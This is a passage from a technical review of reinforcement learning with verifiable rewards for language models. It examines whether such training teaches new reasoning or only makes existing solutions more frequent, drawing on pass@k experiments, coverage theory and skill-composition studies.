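where |Π| is the number of models that the base model could be, as far as the method knows. If C doubles, the required number of samples almost doubles. A simple method comes close to this bound: sample many responses to each prompt, keep the most probable one and fine-tune the model on those.

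The bound is a worst case. For every value of C, some family of models requires this many samples, but other families may need fewer. The bound also has two exceptions that matter for RLVR. A method that chooses how many samples to draw for each prompt as it runs can replace ε² with ε. An algorithm that samples from the model as it changes, with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses, can succeed without good coverage if the family of models has the right structure. RLVR also samples from a changing model, and it rewards correctness instead of probability, so the theorem does not strictly limit what RLVR can learn.

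In the worst case, C is as large as the number of possible responses, which grows exponentially with their length. If this were typical of long solutions, the model would almost never sample a correct one, and RLVR would have nothing to reward. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) offers an explanation of why pretraining usually prevents this.

Chen and colleagues define a *coverage profile*, which compares the model with the distribution of text it learned from. For a given N, it is the probability that a response drawn from that distribution is at least N times less probable under the model. Suppose a solution has a probability of 10% in the training text and 0.1% under the model, a ratio of 100. It counts as missed for N = 50 but not for N = 1,000. A smaller missed share is better. They prove that this share determines how well *best-of-N sampling* (drawing N responses and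 keeping the one with the highest reward) can work.

Cross-entropy, the usual measure of success in pretraining, is a poor guide to the profile. It corresponds to the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which tends to grow with the length of the text. Chen and colleagues prove that the missed share is at most this average divided by log(N/e). For a long response with an average of 50, this bound guarantees a missed share of at most 10% only with more than 10²¹⁷ samples.

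Models do much better than this guarantee. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, the average grew in proportion to the length of the responses, but the missed share at the end of training did not. For large N, the missed share also predicted pass@N better than the average did. In some cases the missed share got worse during training while the average kept improving, so the model that predicts text best is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

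The difference arises because a few very bad predictions can make the average loss very high while affecting few responses. Suppose a response makes up one in 1,000 of the responses to a prompt, and the training text has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the response never appears among them, and a model that copies the observed frequencies would then give it a probability of zero. The average loss would be infinite, even though the model had missed only 0.1% of responses. If a model gives a response a thousandth of its proper probability, its pretraining loss rises by about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) every time that response appears, so underestimating a common response adds much more to the loss than underestimating a rare one by the same factor. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction therefore tends to produce good coverage, and that it can do so long before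 the cross-entropy is good.

The proof assumes that the family of models includes one that matches the distribution of the training text exactly. Going from covering text to solving problems also requires the text to contain correct responses to the task with some minimum probability. If 10% of the responses in the text are correct, a missed share of ε at N/10 leads to an error of about 10ε with N samples. If the text contains no correct responses to a kind of problem, the theory gives no reason to expect the model to produce any. Chen and colleagues' proof that coverage is necessary applies only to best-of-N sampling. For methods such as GRPO, they write that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary", and that this is less well understood.

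## Do trained models solve more problems or the same ones more often?

Experiments often show that the trained model does much better with one attempt, but that the base model overtakes it when both have tens or hundreds of attempts. If training followed the odds formula exactly, it would raise the success rate on every problem that the base model sometimes solves, so the trained model would have the higher pass@k for every k.

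Shao and colleagues noticed this pattern in 2024 while developing GRPO, when they tested one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks. A year later, Yue and colleagues tested it much more widely. Their results are the main evidence for the view that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without enabling it to solve new ones.

### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues compared published RLVR models with the models they were trained from. For mathematics, the starting models were Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Most of the trained versions had learned with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and were rewarded only for correct answers. The six benchmarks ranged in difficulty from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and usually made 128 attempts at each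 problem, or 1,024 on the AIME and another competition set.

With one attempt, the trained models scored higher. As the number of attempts, k, grew, the base models caught up and passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems in mathematics and science, the base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two models known for high AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but still fell behind as k grew. The curves were similar for programming tasks and geometry problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

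To see how the gap develops, Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
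| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on the test set, where pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. The first 150 steps had raised test pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8.

The choice of algorithm made little difference. Models trained with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, solved between 23.8% and 28.1% of the test problems with one attempt, and between 67.0% and 69.7% with 256. The base model solved 69.1% with 256 attempts, so some of the trained models could still solve as many problems as the base model at that stage. But pass@1 for all six was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so training was far from making the model reliable on the problems it could already solve.

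### Evidence that the solutions were already there

A trained model with a lower pass@256 than its base model could still have gained some problems while losing more, so Yue and colleagues compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not.

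Success rates on individual problems changed in a similar way. After training, more Minerva problems had a success rate near 100% and fewer had a low nonzero rate, but more also had a rate of zero.

Yue and colleagues also used *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical token probability of one half. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 responses each from the base model and the trained model, then calculated every response's perplexity under the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. The researchers concluded that the base model was already likely to produce such responses.

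Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a single decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token response depends on one token that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base model. That token raises the perplexity by less than 1%, but it makes the response 10,000 times rarer than if the token were certain. The test therefore shows that the trained model's writing is typical of the base model, but not that the base model would find the same solutions in a feasible number of attempts. The lists of solved problems are better evidence for that.

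Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by RLVR and a version trained on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every k tested. A model of this size can therefore learn to solve more problems than the base model does, so size did not limit the RLVR version, which learned only from its own rollouts. But R1 had itself learned partly through reinforcement learning, so this comparison does not show that reinforcement learning can never produce new solutions.

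### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a base model might overtake its trained version partly by guessing. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, they found that the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning. The base model then had at least one sound solution to five of six hard problems, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model to four.

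These checks suggest that guessing was not the main explanation, but the AIME sample is tiny, and errors in a long solution are easy to overlook. As an example of correct reasoning, Yue and colleagues print a base model's solution to a problem about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The method and the answer, 73, are correct. But the solution adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then adds 437 and 2 × 234 to get 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the solution subtracts one from the other.

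Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that ordinary pass@k gives base models too much credit for such answers. They propose *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. If D of G attempts meet both conditions, the estimate is

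1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

This is the usual estimate of pass@k with D in place of the number of correct answers. If a model gives the correct answer in five of 1,000 attempts but reasons correctly in only one of those five, its pass@100 is about 41% and its CoT-Pass@100 is 10%.

Wen and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. With ordinary pass@k, the curves crossed as before. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model was ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every k up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model was trained and so could not have been in its training text. On two easier benchmarks, MATH500 and AMC23, the difference was small because the base model could solve the problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva.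 The researchers attributed this to the benchmark's physics problems and free-form answers, since the training problems were all mathematical and had whole-number answers.

The weak point of this evidence is that a model judged the reasoning, because reading every solution by hand was impractical. The judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, has 8 billion weights. It checked each solution several times, and the researchers reported results under three rules: accepting a solution if any check passed it, if most did, or only if all did. In the preprint of the same paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that repeated checks sometimes gave conflicting verdicts, and that the judge could accept flawed reasoning or reject sound reasoning.

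These errors can affect the two models unequally. If the judge wrongly rejects half of all sound solutions, a base model with one sound solution in 1,024 attempts would lose credit for the problem half of the time, while a trained model with 100 sound solutions would almost never lose it. Wrong rejections could therefore create a gap at large k even if both models can solve the problem. To reduce this risk, Wen and colleagues read cases in which a model had a few correct answers but the judge had accepted none of the reasoning, and they confirmed the errors it had found. Their result is good evidence that guessing raises the base model's AIME scores at large k, but the size of the remaining gap is less certain.

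Programs can be checked without a judge, because a guess is unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model its RLVR training started from. The trained model had higher pass@k on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. A second RLVR model, Skywork-OR1, also outperformed that distilled model, and at large k the two differed only on medium and hard problems.

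But coverage on coding tasks does sometimes fall. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) trained a small Qwen coding model with GRPO and tested it on short Python tasks. Pass@1 rose from 42.3% to 56.7%, while pass@256 fell from 91.5% to 85.6%. Guessing therefore cannot explain every crossing, but RLVR does not always cause one, as the opposite results on LiveCodeBench show.

### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

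Although the verifier checks only the answer, Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, as long as it leads to the correct answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

For example, suppose 20% of a model's rollouts use sound reasoning and the rest use flawed reasoning. If 90% of the sound rollouts and 10% of the flawed ones reach the correct answer, the overall success rate is 26%. In a large group, the sound rollouts then have an average advantage of about +1.46 and the flawed ones about −0.36. A flawed rollout that reaches the correct answer still has a positive advantage, but flawed rollouts fail so often that training makes them less common overall.

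GRPO stops pushing the model towards sound reasoning once every answer in a group is correct, even if some of the reasoning is still wrong. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model answered most of the training problems correctly almost every time after 400 steps. For the median problem in that set, the judge still found errors in roughly 30% of the rollouts with correct answers, and GRPO could no longer remove them.

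The researchers also fine-tuned the original base model on rollouts from different stages of this training. Later rollouts produced better models, and those from the finished DAPO model raised the base model's pass@1 on the AIME to about the DAPO model's level. Later rollouts were better training material even when the judge had found errors in them, so RLVR had evidently improved the text of the solutions as well as the share of correct answers. But this result concerns pass@1, so it fits both explanations. The base model may have learned something new from the rollouts, or it may have learned which of its own ways of reasoning to use.

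### Why coverage falls

Training reinforces the correct solutions that the model samples, so common solutions gain more than rare ones. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 20% of attempts and by method B in 2%, and fails in the other 78%. Both methods earn the full reward. If each of the three outcomes has its own softmax score, the policy gradient is 0.2 × 0.78 = 0.156 for A's score and 0.02 × 0.78 ≈ 0.016 for B's.

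If training continues in small steps until the success rate reaches 99%, method A accounts for about 98.4% of attempts and method B for 0.6%. B becomes less than a third as common as before, even though it earned the full reward every time. The odds formula would keep the ratio at ten to one, but it describes the best distribution under a KL penalty, and many RLVR runs don't use one. A very small penalty may not help. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

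Losing method B does no harm on this problem, because the model now almost always succeeds with A. But another problem may be solvable only with B, and because the model uses the same weights for both problems, training on the first can make B rarer on the second too. If the success rate on the second problem falls from 2% to 0.6%, its pass@256 falls from 99% to 79%. At a success rate of 0.1%, its pass@256 would be 23%.

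Training on the second problem could in principle repair the damage, but most groups of eight will contain no correct rollout and so provide no training signal. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* points out that updates from easier problems keep changing the weights in the meantime, and the model may lose the rare solution before training has reinforced it often enough.

Some of Yue and colleagues' other experiments support this account. They raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the training had done more than make the model's choices less random. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8, which gives rare solutions a better chance of appearing, also raised pass@128. However, they stopped that run after 220 steps, before pass@1 had levelled off, so the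 shorter training may also have helped preserve coverage.

### Training for too long

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame much of the loss on updates that have little left to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the problems, with eight rollouts per problem each time. These are the averages over Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems:

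| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The first five epochs raised pass@1 by nearly 11 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.5. The next 15 lowered pass@256 by about as much again but raised pass@1 by only 0.4 points. Meanwhile, the model's success rate on the training problems rose from 69% after epoch 5 to 77%. By the end of training, it solved 64% of them in at least seven of eight rollouts, up from 16% at the start.

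Yuan and colleagues call this *overtraining* and define it relative to the measure one wants to improve. Overtraining for pass@256 begins very early. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on this problem can raise pass@1, but it can barely raise pass@256 and can make other solutions rarer.

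To test this, they trained separate models, each updated only on problems with a given number of successes in eight rollouts. Updating only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Updating on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

GRPO would get no training signal from groups in which every rollout fails, but this experiment gave every wrong rollout a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. The updates made the sampled wrong answers less probable, which left more probability for everything else, including correct answers. The model could also sometimes solve many of these problems already. A problem with a success rate of 5% has a pass@256 of almost 100%, but eight rollouts will all fail 66% of the time.

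### Counting gains and losses

A fall in pass@256 is a net figure, so the model may still have learned to solve some new problems. Yuan and colleagues tracked 976 problems from Minerva, OlympiadBench and the 2025 AIME, with 256 attempts at each. The base model solved 711 of them at least once. After 20 epochs, the trained model solved 38 of the other 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

They take the 38 problems as evidence that RLVR can extend what a model solves, even while overall coverage falls. But some of these problems may have changed category by chance. A problem with a steady success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and the model may then solve it in the next test without having changed.

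Yuan and colleagues calculate how likely this is. Suppose that the success rate on a problem stays the same, and the two tests together produce c correct attempts. The chance that all c fall in the second test is

C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This chance is 50% for one correct attempt, 25% for two and about 3% for five. Of the 38 gains, 21 came from a single correct attempt, and only three from five or more. Even those three are not conclusive, because the researchers tested so many problems. If 100 problems had unchanged success rates and five correct attempts each over the two tests, about three would look like gains by chance. One of the three observed gains had at least ten correct attempts, which is much harder to explain by luck.

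The losses are more certain. The base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times, and the trained model never solved them. Chance alone would produce 32 such cases only if there were more than 1,000 problems with five correct attempts each, more than the researchers tested. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would also have been about equally common, but there were four times as many losses.

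After two epochs, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems, but across six checkpoints it solved 134 at least once. It solved 68 of those at two or more checkpoints in a row, which Yuan and colleagues consider hard to attribute to a single lucky attempt. But the base model may have missed these problems by bad luck. If the success rate stayed at 0.3% per attempt, a problem that the base model happened to miss would still have a 29% chance of being solved at both of any two given checkpoints.

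Other counts also show gains alongside losses, in different proportions:

| Comparison with the starting model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, 2024 AIME (30 problems) | 0 | 4 |
| Yue and colleagues, LiveCodeBench (about 50 problems) | 1 | 4 |
| Yuan and colleagues, three benchmarks (976 problems) | 38 (3.9%) | 152 (15.6%) |
| Kim and colleagues, average of five benchmarks | 5.4% | 6.3% |

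When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, the gains and losses nearly balanced. The net loss of 0.9 points is well within the 3.7-point margin of error for GRPO's average pass@256 over three training runs. The average also gives each of three 30-problem AIME exams as much weight as the 500-problem MATH500. On the 2025 AIME alone, the margin was 12.6 points, or nearly four problems.

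Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found a rise in coverage when they tested OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, at 13 stages of RLVR on GSM8K. On 128 problems, pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems. They first tested the model at step 200 rather than before RLVR, so the comparison leaves out any gain or loss in the first 200 steps.

Bangera and Gupta also planted arithmetic errors in the model's reasoning and trained probes to detect them from its activations. The probes were about equally accurate at every stage. This fits the view that RLVR mainly changes how the model uses existing abilities, at least for simple arithmetic in a small model.

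Across these studies, most of the rise in pass@1 comes from solving the same problems more often. There is some evidence that trained models solve new problems, but much stronger evidence that they lose the ability to solve others, except on LiveCodeBench, where two RLVR models clearly extended their coverage. The largest model in these comparisons has 32 billion weights, and companies train much larger ones, often for longer.

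### Keeping rare solutions

If too many updates go to problems that the model already solves, a simple remedy is to stop earlier or skip those problems. Yuan and colleagues tried several versions of this. They started from a training method that gives correct rollouts less weight than wrong ones, which already preserves more coverage than the plain method:

| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
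|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| All problems, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| All problems, 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Skipping problems with at least 6 of 8 correct | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Bayesian Boundary Gating, the paper's own method, weights each problem by how much an update could still raise pass@16. About 67% of the weight goes to problems with no success in eight rollouts and 23% to those with one, and the method skips problems with four or more successes. It restored pass@256 to the base model's level on both benchmarks, but its pass@1 was one to two points lower than that of training on every problem for 20 epochs. The skipped problems still take computing time, because the software has to sample rollouts to identify them.

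On the 2025 AIME, the same method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%. This looks like the largest improvement in the study, but it amounts to only three problems on a 30-problem exam. Yuan and colleagues also ran each method only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues' method, Flat-RLVR, keeps all the problems but changes the updates. At regular intervals, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most harms the training objective, calculates the update at the shifted weights, and applies it to the original ones. This favours weights that still work well after small changes. With GRPO on the model with 1.5 billion weights, Flat-RLVR cut the share of lost problems from 6.3% to 2.8% and raised the share gained from 5.4% to 6.3%, while average pass@1 fell from 15.6% to 15.2%. On the Python tasks, it recovered 4.0 of the 5.9 points of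 pass@256 that GRPO had lost, but lowered pass@1 by 2.2 points.

A more direct remedy is to make pass@k itself the objective, and Yuan and colleagues list several research groups that have designed rewards for this. The formula for pass@k shows what such a reward would do. If the success rate p rises slightly, pass@k rises by

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

times as much. A correct rollout makes a difference to a group of k only if the other k − 1 all fail, so successes on easy problems hardly count.

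For k = 8, this factor is about 7.5 at a success rate of 1%, 3.8 at 10% and 0.06 at 50%. Training would therefore concentrate on problems that the model rarely solves, which is also why pass@1 suffers. A model that solves a problem in half of its attempts already has a pass@8 of 99.6%, so the reward does almost nothing to raise its success rate, and someone who asks for a single answer will get a wrong one half of the time. A smaller k is a compromise. For k = 2, the factor is 1 at a success rate of 50%, the same as in ordinary training, and falls to 0.2 at 90%.

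## Problems on which no sampled attempt succeeds

Rewarding pass@k steers training towards rare successes, but it still requires at least one success. If every rollout on a problem fails, the model can improve on that problem only by learning from other problems that need some of the same skills or from help that developers add to the training.

### Learning to combine known skills

Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RLVR can teach a model that knows two functions to apply one after the other. They wrote 25 short functions that transform strings of characters and gave them meaningless names so that the model could not guess what they did. For example, func_15 puts every character in angle quotation marks, and func_16 removes immediate repeats. Applying func_16 to "aab" and then func_15 to the result gives «a»«b», while the opposite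 order gives «a»«a»«b».

In the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved problems with a single function while it could see the function's code. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions with the code removed from the prompts, so it had to remember what each function does. This method is called rejection fine-tuning. In the second stage, the model saw only function names. The researchers compared three kinds of training for this stage, and tested each on combinations of functions that the second stage had left out:

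| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| GRPO on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training with GRPO on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on chains of four functions from 1% to about 15%, although the model was never trained on chains longer than two.

The model that practised single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right. If its errors on each function were independent, it would have solved about 81% of pairs (0.9²) and 73% of triples (0.9³), so errors on single functions were not its main problem. The researchers had Gemini-2.5-Pro classify the models' answers to three-function problems. More than half of this model's failures ignored the nesting, for example by analysing only one function, and more than 35% misunderstood it. The model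 trained on pairs never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

The new habit carried over to Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. The RLVR training included no Countdown puzzles, but some models had learned the basic skills for them through fine-tuning. Those models solved 17% of three-number puzzles without any RLVR, 20% after RLVR on single string functions, and 35% after RLVR that included pairs of functions. A model without the Countdown fine-tuning failed completely, even after training on pairs of string functions.

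### Can reweighting explain the gains?

These results do not fit the simplest form of the claim that RLVR only reweights existing answers. According to the odds formula, training raises the probability of rollouts that earn a reward. No rollout on a chain of three or more functions earned a reward, yet the success rate on such chains rose. Training must have strengthened something that correct solutions to these longer chains share with the rewarded rollouts, such as working out the inner function first and passing its result to the outer one.

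Lifan Yuan and colleagues also cite pass@k results. On chains of five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, whereas the lead shrinks in experiments where training mainly sharpens what the model can already do. They call this clear evidence of a new skill, but a growing lead can also appear when training only makes existing successes more frequent. Suppose training raises the success rate on every problem from 0.01% to 1%. The trained model then leads by 1 point with one attempt, 62 points with 100 and 90 points with 1,024, but with 100,000 attempts both models solve nearly every problem. A lead that is still growing at 1,024 attempts therefore shows only that the base model succeeds very rarely, if at all.

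Someone who thinks training only elicits existing abilities can reply that the model could already solve pairs. Its pass@k on pairs was high before the second stage, so GRPO had successes to reward, and those successes contained the right procedure. On this view, training made the procedure common, and the model could then solve longer chains by repeating it more times.

This reply is plausible, but it changes the claim from one about answers to one about procedures. The model had the answers to five-function problems in the sense that it knew every function involved, but most of the answers did not appear even in 1,024 sampled attempts. Lifan Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that combines existing capabilities to solve problems the model could not solve before. By that definition the model learned a new skill. A defender of the elicitation view can accept all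 the measurements and reject only the definition.

Getting better at individual steps is sometimes enough for a model to solve problems it had failed in every sampled attempt. Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems. In one of these, the model adds letters position by position as if they were numbers from 0 to 25, so combining A,C,Z with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The tests chained two to five operations. Before training, the models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on that group.

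In the string experiment, by contrast, practice on single functions barely improved performance on chains. The results probably differ because a row of terms looks like ordinary addition, which the models could already carry out from one end to the other, while the string model mostly ignored the nesting. Practice on single steps helps when unreliable steps are the main cause of failure, but does little if the model cannot combine the steps.

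### New patterns in Countdown

Chaining more functions means repeating a known procedure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) distinguish this from combining known operations in a new arrangement in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*. They used Countdown because every solution has a clear structure. For example, 8/2 + 3 and 9/3 + 5 both have the pattern A/B + C. There are 18 such patterns for three numbers and 96 for four.

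Qwen2.5 models were trained with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 2% of five-number puzzles before training and 68% afterwards. On six-number puzzles, its success rate rose from 1% to 41%.

For the test of new arrangements, the researchers removed the pattern A/B + C from the training puzzles, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it. They then gave the base model and the trained model 1,024 attempts at every test puzzle and counted how often each used a removed pattern correctly on a puzzle that called for it:

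| Removed pattern | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A/B + C/D | 24 | 7,159 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
| A/(B/C + D) | 0 | 438 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 21 |

The test set had ten puzzles for each pattern, so each count is out of 10,240 attempts. The base model never succeeded with three of the 15 patterns, so its average success rate with each was below about 0.03%. It sometimes wrote each of the three, but on the wrong puzzles. The trained model had learned when to use them without being rewarded for doing so.

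Park and colleagues say that their results are compatible with both readings. The base model produced every pattern and occasionally solved most kinds of puzzle, which can be taken as evidence for elicitation. But the researchers also note that the base models scored about as well as random guessing would, because they tried one expression after another until they ran out of space. If the rare successes were luck, they are poor evidence of a hidden skill.

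The structure of a solution affected how reliably the models learned it. For patterns whose main operation is division, the smallest model was right 61% of the time when a simple part came before a complicated one, as in A/(B − C/D). It was right 77% of the time when the complicated part came first, and 88% when the two parts were equally complicated. In the hardest case, the model has to commit to division before it has written the divisor. When a model had to write the operation before both parts, so that it had to plan ahead in either order, most of the difference between the two unequal arrangements disappeared.

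*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes experiments in an artificial system of rewriting rules, where the researchers knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. RLVR first made individual rewriting steps more reliable. The model then began to merge several steps into single valid shortcuts, which it reused on other problems. Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but many were invalid. In a separate test on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO found shortened solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before that training.

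### Skills that stay separate

In other experiments, models combined skills much less. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) generated mathematics problems from 40 templates, trained Qwen models on separate skills, and tested them on problems that need two skills together. For example, a model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1.

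RLVR clearly helped with harder versions of familiar problems, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice on an eight-sided one. It helped only a little with problems that combined skills, and hardly at all when the usual method no longer worked.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues argue that this does not contradict their findings, because the *OMEGA* models were never trained to combine skills. Their own model also did not learn to combine functions when it was trained on them one at a time. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on single skills was often not enough for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks also improved the single skills.

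Practice on combinations also helps with realistic mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the model needs the answer to one to solve the next. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights reached 69.4% accuracy after training on joined pairs, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

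However, practice on combinations is not always sufficient. *Select and Improve* (2026) used RLVR to train models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Models improved substantially if their earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but otherwise did not improve at all, even though they could solve the separate parts. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the string experiment. The outcome may depend on whether the model ever completes a chain by itself, as the string model sometimes did with pairs.

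### Every component but no complete solution

Qu tested this explanation directly. The framework in *Primitives and Paths* places a model in one of three regimes for a given task, depending on what it can do before RLVR:

- *Amplification*: the model has the component skills and samples complete solutions often enough for training to reward them. RLVR should mainly make it more reliable.
- *Composition-limited*: the model has the component skills but rarely or never samples a complete solution. RLVR may teach the combination if some successes are within reach.
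- *Acquisition-limited*: the model lacks at least one component skill. It probably needs other training first.

The experiment used two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping the tens digit if the sum is 10 or more. Starting from 48210, F gives 82104, and G then gives 12104. Each problem involved two to four operations, including both F and G, and the verifier accepted an answer only if every intermediate string was correct.

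Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training and then the same 150 updates with GRPO. The table shows pass@64 on 150 test problems before and after GRPO, with the later figure averaged over three runs:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
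| F, then 300 combined examples | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

After learning F and G separately, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly. The two Qwen models still gained nothing from GRPO, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A hundred examples combining F and G were enough for them to start improving with GRPO.

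Gemma also started at zero and then learned to solve about half of the problems, but it had a few earlier successes to build on. Qu found that before GRPO it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, all 9,600 attempts on the test problems would fail about 64% of the time, so the test was too small to reliably reveal any success.

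Gemma's result partly supports both sides. GRPO needed a few existing successes, as the elicitation view predicts, but it raised the frequency of a solution from once in tens of thousands of attempts to about half of them. Qu counts such gains as learning to combine skills, not just sharpening.

The framework is less well supported as a predictor of results. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that measuring component skills predicts results better than measuring how often the model samples complete solutions. The operations are also far simpler than the steps of a mathematical proof, and people can divide a proof into steps in many ways.

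### The edge of competence

Researchers usually can't know what a model saw in pretraining, so they can't tell whether a problem is new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by pretraining their own small models on generated arithmetic word problems that take two to ten operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of different lengths. An attempt counted as correct only if both the steps and the final answer were right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

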